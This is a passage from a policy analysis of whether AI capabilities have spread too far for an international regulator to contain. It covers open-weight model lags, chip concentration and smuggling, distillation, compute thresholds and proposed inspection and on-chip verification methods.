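Some opponents of restrictions on open models go further and argue that restrictions could reduce safety. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, by an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, considers countries that cannot afford to train their own frontier models but can run and adapt open-weight models on their own computers. If richer countries cut off access to these models without offering a supervised alternative, users may turn to informal channels, depend more on foreign cloud companies, or choose suppliers outside Western regulation. Authorities would then see less of what people do with AI.

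The evidence that AI has spread too far to contain is suggestive but indirect. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisations had prohibited. Both findings show people evading restrictions, but the first concerns chips and the second concerns public AI services at work. Neither measures what happens when a developer withholds weights. Regulators already cannot see someone running a downloaded model on a private computer, so withholding the next model would not make that person harder to detect.

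The argument is more convincing for a hospital or ministry that would accept supervision to get a good model. A regulator that restricted open weights would be wise to offer such users affordable, monitored access.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* accepts that models will spread and still recommends an international body with functions like the IAEA's. Under its proposal, chips would carry tamper-resistant components that record large training runs and limit unauthorised copies of the most capable models. But it also describes people running compressed models on ordinary consumer hardware, where checks built into data-centre chips would not apply.

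### When frontier capability becomes cheap

The critics' best answer to the point about concentrated chips is that it applies only to today's frontier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a capability that required 10,000 chips in 2022 would require just one chip a little over eight years later. Barnett cites estimates ranging from a factor of three to a factor of sixty each year, and at the highest rate the same fall would take little more than two years.

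Neither figure is a reliable forecast, because progress may not continue at the same rate over such a range and some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. But Barnett accepts that regulation based on compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Developers can also get below a compute threshold by *distillation*, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one.

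Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have studied whether cheap models must eventually catch up. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argued that limits on total compute may not keep frontier capability from becoming available everywhere. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, showed that the answer depends on what people want from a model. They compare a frontier developer that spends exponentially more on training each year with a developer on a fixed budget. Better chips and algorithms help both, so the effective compute of the frontier developer grows by a factor *b* each year, and that of the other by a smaller factor *a*. If both start with compute *C*₀ and performance is a function *P* of compute, the gap after *t* years is

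*P*(*b*ᵗ*C*₀) − *P*(*a*ᵗ*C*₀).

When performance has a ceiling, the gap between the leading model and a cheaper one eventually shrinks to nothing, because the cheaper model keeps improving after the leader has almost run out of room. Without a ceiling, and assuming reasonably regular growth, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log log *C*, which is extremely slow. A programmer who wants hour-long tasks done correctly will eventually find cheap models almost as good, because no model can succeed more than 100% of the time, but one who wants the longest possible task done may always prefer the frontier model.

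Some dangers resemble the hour-long task. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, a better model may add little to the harm, and Fogelson and colleagues expect many developers to reach that threshold eventually. Limits on compute would then only delay the spread. But in a contest between attackers and defenders, or where harm depends on how many targets an attacker can reach, frontier models could keep their advantage. The theory cannot be used to predict how long the delay would last. Frontier models may pull further ahead for a time, and companies that keep their improvements secret would slow the others down.

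This answer supports a weaker version of the critics' argument, that a regulator can contain a capability for a while but not permanently. Whether the delay is worth the effort depends on what governments do with it. A few months might be enough to repair many of the software flaws a new model can find, but hardly enough to prepare hospitals for an engineered disease.

Governments could try to slow the fall in costs, but *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that only very tight limits on compute would dramatically slow algorithmic progress. Barnett proposes restricting some research directly and having inspectors interview researchers. He admits that states could refuse access to classified programmes, and that such controls would be far less effective if AI could do the research itself. He argues that governments should act early because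 nobody can identify in advance the point after which restraint becomes impossible. A sceptic could reply that, for the same reason, nobody can show that the point has not already passed.

### Three Hoover papers, three policies

Koonin discusses two other Hoover papers that express the same alarm but recommend different policies. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) wants the United States and China to negotiate AI arms control and companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. The two countries would use their joint dominance to prevent the spread of models as capable as Mythos, an Anthropic system that found flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades in widely used software. He thinks China has a reason to negotiate now because it is behind and fears an American attack. Koonin would expect both sides to cheat as the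 military value of AI increased.

Ferguson also cites Anthropic's estimate that others, including open-source developers, will match Mythos within six to eighteen months. That timeline undermines his proposal, because the United States and the Soviet Union took eighteen years to reach their first nuclear arms agreement, according to Zelikow and colleagues. Negotiators would have to move far faster or write the rules for a later generation of models.

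The diplomat and historian Philip Zelikow and his co-authors, who include the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, consider past arms control a poor model for AI, partly because companies rather than governments control the technology. They want the United States and its allies to work with private companies to assess threats and develop defences, and would leave regulation to national authorities. They see a possible role for a group of chip-supplying countries, because the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel dominate the hardware supply chain outside China. China could join this wider group, but not the coalition of the United States and its allies.

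None of the three papers proposes a universal regulator. Their disagreement comes largely from different estimates of how much control governments have over the frontier. Ferguson thinks two governments have enough control to make a bargain, and Zelikow and colleagues think the supplier countries may have enough to set conditions. Koonin thinks no group of governments has enough to constrain development worldwide.

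### The facts in dispute

The argument from diffusion depends on several factual claims:

- Models that anyone can download are close behind the frontier and will stay close.
- The cost of reaching a given capability is falling so fast that limits on compute would stop working before a treaty could take effect.
- Advanced chips and large data centres are spreading beyond a small number of identifiable owners.
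- Inspectors cannot find hidden sites or tell what the known ones are doing.
- The gravest dangers have a fixed threshold, so that a cheap model eventually becomes about as dangerous as an expensive one.

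## How far AI has spread, measured

### Months behind the best closed models

Several groups now measure how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models. They take an open-weight model's score on a set of tests and find the date when a closed model first scored as high. The time since that date is the open-weight model's lag.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On 4 November the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because no better open model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

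The gap has not closed steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the average gap at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

Government testers find longer lags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. CAISI's method comes from school examinations, with AI models as the students and test tasks as the questions. It assumes that a model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

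*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)),

and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests. On the tests that DeepSeek itself chose to report, the same model seemed only two months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, and some of them are not public, so a developer could not have prepared for them. The eight-month figure is therefore the more trustworthy one for that model. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag: GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of the previous December.

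Open-weight models' lag in hacking ability matters more to a regulator than their average lag. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short security tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a later measurement by Epoch AI, which is at the upper end of AISI's mid-2026 range. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

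An early measurement of how far AI has spread came in July with Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test with 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, the best models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

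All these lags are based on test scores, and Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores. The lags also start from the day a closed model went on sale, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A regulator that could test models before release would therefore have longer than these lags to act.

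The best open-weight models trail the frontier by about three to eight months, depending on the test, so the critics are right that they are close. Whether they stay close depends partly on money. Interconnects expects Chinese open-weight developers to have trouble raising funds, which would affect their models three to nine months later. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

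### Who publishes the weights

Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter's traffic leaves out people who run models on their own machines or go directly to OpenAI or Google, so it doesn't represent AI use worldwide. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both.

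These figures pose a problem for proposals, such as Belfield's, that start with the United States and its allies. An agency without China as a member would have no authority over Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba. It could stop Amazon or OpenAI from publishing weights, but users in its member states could still download a Chinese model of similar ability.

Publishing a model's weights does not teach others how to train one, so models can spread quickly while the ability to train them hardly spreads at all. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers had withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models it counted from 2025.

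### Who can train a frontier model

Any count of AI developers depends on the threshold for inclusion. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) includes every model trained with more than 10²³ operations. Training at that scale costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, which many universities and medium-sized companies could afford, so the count is a poor measure of how many developers are at the frontier.

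Stanford HAI uses Epoch AI's hand-picked list of notable models. In 2025 American organisations released 50 of the listed models, Chinese organisations 30 and South Korean ones 5. Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong had one each. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba accounted for 42. Even these numbers overstate how many organisations work at the frontier, because a model can make the list if other researchers cite it often.

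Training compute is a stricter measure. In a chart last updated in August 2026, the commentator Dror Poleg adds up Epoch AI's compute estimates for the models it lists. The United States and China account for nearly all of the total. The estimates have become less reliable because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the details needed to calculate them. Epoch AI labels its estimates for GPT-5 (6.6 × 10²⁵ operations) and xAI's Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶) as speculative.

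On this evidence, perhaps a dozen companies in two countries can train a model at the frontier or within about half a year of it. South Korea is a distant third.

### Where the chips are

Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. Capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI used customs records to estimate in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself.

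Ownership is just as concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips, and their share had fallen over time. An older Epoch AI estimate, from May 2025, gave China 15% of the performance of large computing clusters. That estimate covers only the clusters researchers could find, while the 5% figure counts chips by owner, so the gap between them does not show a decline. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the cluster figures for China as a lower bound because little is known about the country's computing infrastructure.

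More people can rent advanced chips than own them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 count in which 30 countries had public cloud sites offering chips used for AI. The United States and China had 49 such sites between them, and the rest of the world had 52. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. A newcomer with enough money could in principle rent some of it, but usually from one of a few very large companies.

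Chip manufacturing is the most concentrated part of the supply chain. According to Stanford HAI, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main alternative, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028.

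These figures give little support to the critics' claim that advanced hardware is spreading beyond a few identifiable owners, because the largest owners' share has been rising. The exception is undeclared hardware.

### Smuggled chips

American export controls bar the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. That would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. An earlier estimate by Grunewald and Fist put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at over 100,000.

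In trade records for 2024 and 2025, China reported $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Epoch AI considers the difference of more than $3 billion consistent with smuggling, though customs records can also differ for innocent reasons. American prosecutors broke up a network for moving $160 million worth of chips, which is about a twentieth of that difference.

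The median estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips is about 4% of the world's AI compute, so the controls have kept China's share small. But that many chips would be enough for about twenty simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations, each using 32,000 chips for 90 days. The chips are probably scattered across many data centres, which makes such runs harder to organise. Even so, an international chip registry would start with hundreds of thousands of chips missing from its records, and a single frontier run needs only a small part of them.

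### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation lets a developer reproduce some of a strong model's abilities without having its weights. The developer sends the strong model a large number of questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers. The strong model's owner has already paid for the experiments and human ratings that made those answers good.

The extra training takes very little compute. Suppose a developer already has a model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion fragments of text, and collects a billion fragments of answers from a stronger model. Training on the answers takes about

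6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²⁰ operations,

a ten-thousandth of the original run and the equivalent of one chip working for 17 days. At the $4.50 per million fragments that CAISI lists for OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini, the answers would cost $4,500. Answers from a frontier model would cost more, but still very little compared with training one. A training threshold would hardly register any of this, since it counts the operations used to train the new model and ignores those that went into the one it learned from.

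Epoch AI lists three ways for developers with little compute to keep up: distillation, improving algorithms and data faster than their richer rivals, and copying the innovations those rivals publish. Developers rarely disclose their training data, so it is hard to establish how much each method contributes.

In tests run mostly by the companies themselves, Kimi K3 almost equalled OpenAI's Sol at work in a computer terminal, scoring 88.3 points to Sol's 88.8, but it was far behind at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. That would make sense if the closed models refused to write exploits and so left nothing to copy. But Moonshot may instead have put less effort into computer security, and test results alone cannot show which explanation is right.

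Distilling a closed model, unlike copying a file of weights, requires continued access to its owner's service. The owner can see the requests and close suspicious accounts, although a careful customer can spread the requests over many accounts and make them look ordinary. Nobody can distil a model that its developer keeps entirely private. Distillation therefore helps followers stay within a few months of the models on sale, but is a poor way to overtake them.

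### Two effects of cheaper training

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year as chips and algorithms improve. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) gives some early examples. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

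Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of AI capabilities becoming cheaper. The *access effect* is that more developers can afford a given capability. The *performance effect* is that every developer, including those with the most to spend, gets a better model for the same money. They imagine a large company, a medium-sized one and a small research group, each with a fixed budget. The large company reaches a new capability first, followed by the medium-sized company and eventually the research group. By then the large company has a newer capability that the others lack.

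Critics of a global regulator can cite this trend because the research group now has a capability that once belonged to a very large company. Advocates can cite it too, since that company is still ahead and easy to find.

The model by Pilz and colleagues understates the leading developers' advantage in two ways. It holds spending constant, although the largest developers have increased theirs much faster than others, and it applies the same improvements to every developer, although companies keep many of their own secret. The model also makes diffusion look slower than it is, because it assumes that developers can use only models they have trained themselves, which leaves out downloaded weights and distillation.

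Some algorithmic progress also favours rich developers more than the model assumes. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago, reports that the improvements that matter most for large models also take the most compute to find and test. EA Crux Project's *Algorithms (AI Capabilities)*, a summary of research on algorithmic progress, attributes 91% of the gains at the scale of the 2025 frontier to two innovations whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. Small developers therefore gain less from such innovations than the headline rate of progress suggests.

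### A fixed threshold over four years

Consider a training run of 10²⁶ operations on chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so the developer needs

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips.

Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same capability by two-thirds each year. After two years the developer would need a ninth as many chips, about 3,600, and after four years about 400.

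Recent estimates of the actual rate are mostly higher. The trade website Aigazine reports that Scher's 2025 estimate centres on about tenfold a year, with wide error bars, and that 2025 estimates by Anson Ho and co-authors range from threefold to eightfold. The EA Crux Project gives a slower rate, with the requirement halving every eight months and a plausible range of five to fourteen months. The table repeats the calculation at each rate, assuming the chips themselves do not improve.

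| Fall in the compute required | Chips now | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half every eight months | 32,000 | 4,000 | 500 |
| Threefold a year (illustrative) | 32,000 | 3,600 | 400 |
| Eightfold a year | 32,000 | 500 | 8 |
| Tenfold a year | 32,000 | 320 | 3 |

Even at the fastest rate, the hardware needed after two years is still a cluster that costs millions of dollars. After four years, it ranges from a small data centre to a single computer, depending on the rate. The bottom rows are the least reliable because they extend short-term rates across four years. This uncertainty is a problem for anyone drafting a treaty, because negotiators could not know whether a threshold would stay useful for one year or for four.

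The European Union's AI Act sets a fixed threshold, presuming that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would fall below that threshold in about two years if the compute needed falls threefold each year, or in one year if it falls tenfold.

Some capable models already fall below the compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that eight leading open-weight models released between May 2025 and January 2026, from DeepSeek-R1's update to Kimi K2.5, each used between 4 × 10²⁴ and 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. On Epoch AI's capability index, Kimi K2.5 scores 148, Grok 4 scores 147 and GPT-5 scores 150, with overlapping margins of error. If the compute estimates are roughly right, Kimi K2.5 used less than a tenth of GPT-5's compute and about a ninetieth of Grok 4's. Under the rule, the two American models would be presumed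 to pose a systemic risk, but the Chinese model, the only one of the three that anyone can download, would not.

Regulators are also under pressure to raise thresholds. The compute used for the largest training runs has doubled about every six months, so more models cross a fixed threshold each year, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶. A single threshold cannot work for long both for supervising only the few most advanced developers, which calls for raising it, and for supervising everyone who can build something as dangerous as today's frontier models, which calls for lowering it. At the threefold rate, a developer with 400 chips could reproduce today's 10²⁶-operation model four years from now. If the leaders' compute kept doubling every six months, they would by then be using 256 times as much as they do now.

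However, the threshold can't be lowered indefinitely. A developer could reach 10²³ operations, a figure that European guidelines already use to help identify general-purpose models, with only about 32 chips running for 90 days, and a global body could hardly inspect everyone who has that many chips.

### What no longer needs a large cluster

Some AI capabilities don't require a large training run. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ operations to train. One modern chip could do that many in three days. They think similar tools could play an important part in designing biological weapons, and a regulator that looked only for large training runs would miss these tools.

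Smaller general language models are catching up with much larger ones for many purposes. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, with 32 billion weights, achieves results comparable to Grok 4's on several tests, although Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many. OLMo's developers achieved this largely by selecting and cleaning their training data.

Running a capable model takes even less hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the performance of frontier models from no more than a year earlier. In Mozilla's comparison of September 2026, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the overall leader on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. A person at home can therefore run a model that is noticeably worse than the frontier but may be better than any that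 existed when a treaty negotiation began.

The clearest danger so far is in computer security. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, from fixes that its developers had published but not yet sent to users. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, though the network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-protected company would be a harder target. AISI found that the safeguards on the open models it tested were barely an obstacle, and estimated that one long attack attempt cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for a closed model from Anthropic.

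## What an international inspectorate could check

Part of the argument from diffusion is that inspectors can neither find hidden sites nor tell what the known ones are doing. Whether this is true matters to governments because, as the Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* points out, an agreement may be politically possible only if each state can find out whether the others are complying. Some researchers have started from nuclear inspectors' existing methods, and others from what engineers could add to chips and data centres.

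### Borrowing from nuclear inspectors

About once a year, the IAEA's safeguards department assesses whether each state is using its nuclear material only for civilian purposes. It compares the state's reports with what IAEA inspectors collect and with information from other sources, such as the press or other states. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) lists the 24 tools the department uses for these three kinds of information and looks for AI counterparts in model development and in compute. Krawec judged each tool by how hard an AI version would be to build, whether it would need several states to cooperate, whether anyone able to introduce it would want to, and whether it could be ready within a year.

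Krawec rates one tool, the IAEA's database of public information, as highly feasible. It collects news reports, journal articles, government publications and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Analysts then confirm or discard each entry. An AI version could gather model releases, patent filings and records of chip shipments. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company.

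Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. AI companies already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, and they could add incident reports and the results of attempts to break the model's safeguards, but they could also stop reporting whenever they liked. The physical inventory listing, an itemised account of all the nuclear material at a facility, gets the lowest of the three ratings. The AI counterpart would list the chips, servers, networking and cooling equipment in a data centre.

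Krawec gives that low rating because only a central agency could compel companies to submit the list, and no such agency exists. The difficulty of counting chips has little to do with it. The rating is therefore a poor argument against creating such an agency. But the ratings suggest that the tools available soonest are also the least useful against a company that wants to hide something.

Inspectors could not check AI chips with the tools that measure nuclear material directly. Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, so detectors at a border can pick them up, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that AI chips give off no such signal. Counting chips also proves less than counting plutonium. If inspectors find all of a state's declared plutonium in storage, they know that none of it is in a bomb. Finding all of a company's declared chips in their racks would not show how they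 are being used, and the company could be training a forbidden model on them.

### What engineers could add to the chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. Physical inspection is deployable now. The chip registry that some of the designs rely on is near-term, meaning it needs engineering work but no new science.

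A registry records where a chip should be, and a location check could test whether it is there. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from less than about 300 kilometres away. The taxonomy cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and cost under $1 million over several years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more doubtful, because current chips are probably not secure enough to stop their owners from tampering with the check. The method looks more useful against smugglers than against governments.

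On-chip metering, which counts the operations a chip performs, still needs research and development. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through its basic software. One stronger design scatters 10,000 small security circuits across the chip. At 40,000 transistors each, they would take up half of one per cent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Another design adds a separate guard processor in a tamper-resistant case, though nobody has published how much this would slow the chip. Neither design has a working prototype.

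Proofs about training are at the same stage. The developer saves snapshots of the weights during training and records which data it used between them. An inspector later picks two consecutive snapshots at random, repeats the training from the first and checks whether the result matches the second. The existing methods rely on rules of thumb and have not been proven secure, and none works at the scale of a frontier run.

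Privacy-preserving checks would let a company show something about its model without revealing the model. The most developed kind uses a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a chip that runs an agreed program on encrypted data and signs the result. It could confirm, for example, that the company had run a particular safety test. According to the taxonomy, trusted execution environments work on one AI chip at a time, while a frontier training run uses thousands. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, but it takes far too much computation to cover a large training run.

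The mechanisms a treaty most needs are thus among the least mature. The taxonomy cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Such features can be imposed on every manufacturer because chipmaking is concentrated. It projects that this concentration will weaken between about 2032 and 2036. These dates are rough, but an agency founded soon would have to rely on simpler tools in its first years.

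A government with a specialised laboratory could probably tamper with any individual chip, but it could hardly alter thousands. The more serious danger is therefore a flaw planted in a whole production run. The taxonomy recommends aiming for hardware that shows evidence of tampering, which inspectors can look for, rather than hardware that makes tampering impossible.

### Inspecting a declared data centre

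*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors could combine these tools. Companies would declare their large collections of chips and what they use them for. Inspectors would then check whether the declarations are true, whether the declared work follows the rules, and whether anyone is doing large-scale work without declaring it.

Suppose a company declares a data centre with 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. In 90 days they could perform

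10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

The company reports that it used about two-thirds of this to train one model and the rest to answer customers' requests. It keeps the weights, code, data and training snapshots ready for testing but does not hand them over.

The inspectors begin with the chips. They compare the company's list with manufacturers' sales records and open racks at random. If a fraction *p* of the entries on a list are false, *k* random checks will find at least one with probability

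1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If 1% of the entries on a list of chips are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Seals and cameras can show whether anyone moves the chips after the inspectors leave. Visits during construction make it harder to build a hidden room.

Next, the inspectors could check the electricity records. Ten thousand chips draw about 10 megawatts, and the inspectors can estimate how much power the declared work should have needed and how long it should have taken. A large excess suggests undeclared work. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) shows that a power meter can prove little by itself. Even if nobody can falsify the reading, the inspectors see only the total, and the company controls how efficiently its machines turn power into computation. The meter also cannot confirm that the declared work took place.

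Experiments in verifying declared AI workloads are at an early stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) recorded the current in a single Nvidia H200 chip, sometimes with training hidden among declared customer requests. The taxonomy reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from power, network and chip-activity data, but when nobody was trying to deceive it.

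Network records could show what enters and leaves the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every outside connection to compute a *hash* of the traffic, a short code that changes if the data change and can't be used to reconstruct them. The inspectors receive the hashes, and the company stores the data. The inspectors later choose some of the hashes, and the company must send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. By the formula above, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing a company that misreported one record in a thousand.

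The device would make it hard to get the results of secret computing out of the building, but it would not stop the computing itself. It exists only as a specification, though its designers expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

Inspectors can get the most direct evidence by repeating some of the work. They rerun a few stretches of the declared training run and check that each leads from one snapshot to the next. They can also rerun a customer's request on the declared model and compare the answers. Until recently a company could blame a mismatch on noise, because AI chips do many low-precision calculations in parallel and the results can vary slightly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) demonstrated that a checker can reproduce a model's answers exactly, without changes to the software that runs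 the model. The demonstration did not cover training.

Inspectors can also interview employees. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 on Gemini, so hiding a large project would require many employees to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues regard interviews and whistleblower protection as the methods that need the least preparation, although these methods work poorly when a violation involves only a few carefully chosen people. Inspectors would also have fewer people to interview if AI did more of the engineering.

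If everything matches, the inspectors can conclude that the declared chips are present, that the sampled work took place as reported, and that they found no sign of other work larger than their margin of error. They cannot conclude that the company has obeyed every rule. With an assumed margin of 5%, about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations could go unnoticed. That is too little for a second frontier run, but it is about a third of Epoch AI's estimates for training some leading open-weight models of 2025. It is also enough to fine-tune the declared model seven times, if each run used 1% of the model's training compute.

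An inspection today would have to rely mainly on the chip count, the company's records and its staff. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually trust the technical methods, but expect that violators could get around them until researchers make substantial progress.

An inspection that finds no violations may soon be out of date. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage considers it plausible that some dangerous change to an AI system could take hours or even seconds, but acknowledges that the most dangerous activities may take months. Periodic visits could be enough if only the slow activities matter. Otherwise, inspectors would need instruments that monitor continuously.

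### Undeclared sites

A secret data centre with 10,000 chips would be hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that the chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but would need cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery. Only 3% of American commercial buildings with a floor area of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building would stand out. A 2023 estimate, probably an undercount, put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, which an inspectorate could feasibly visit. Inspectors would have to go inside because, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others.

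Smaller sites are much harder to spot. A thousand chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and a hundred fit in a 12-metre container. In the study behind the 10-megawatt figure, software examining satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Four sites are a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could be deliberately hidden, although this would be difficult at the upper end.

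A site with a thousand chips would take about eight years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. It could perform 4 × 10²⁴ operations, the low end of Epoch AI's estimates for those same leading open-weight models, in about four months. The inspectors could therefore be fairly confident of finding a secret frontier project, but much less confident of finding one that aimed to reproduce the capabilities of a year or so earlier.

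Inspectors could also search sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace many of the others too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. If a registry captured every new chip, inspectors would have to search for missing chips only once, among those made before the agreement. Satellites would be of little use against a project spread over many small sites, but such a project might need more accomplices, any of whom could report it.

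### Small training runs and published models

Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to work that occupies thousands of chips for months, because they want to avoid intruding on ordinary computing and because small jobs fall within the margins of error. A short fine-tuning run can remove a model's safeguards, but their scheme would not cover it. Detailed network records or logs from the chips might reveal such a run at a declared data centre, but power measurements probably would not. If the chips were rented, the cloud company's bills would show that a customer used them but not what for. An inspector would have nothing to examine if the run took place on a privately owned machine.

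Inspectors can easily study a published model because anyone can download it, but finding everyone who holds a copy is harder. They could recognise an exact copy on a machine they were already searching, but further training changes the weights, and users can remove or forge information about a model's origin. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning that metering strict enough to block attacks from miniature models would disrupt much harmless academic and business work.

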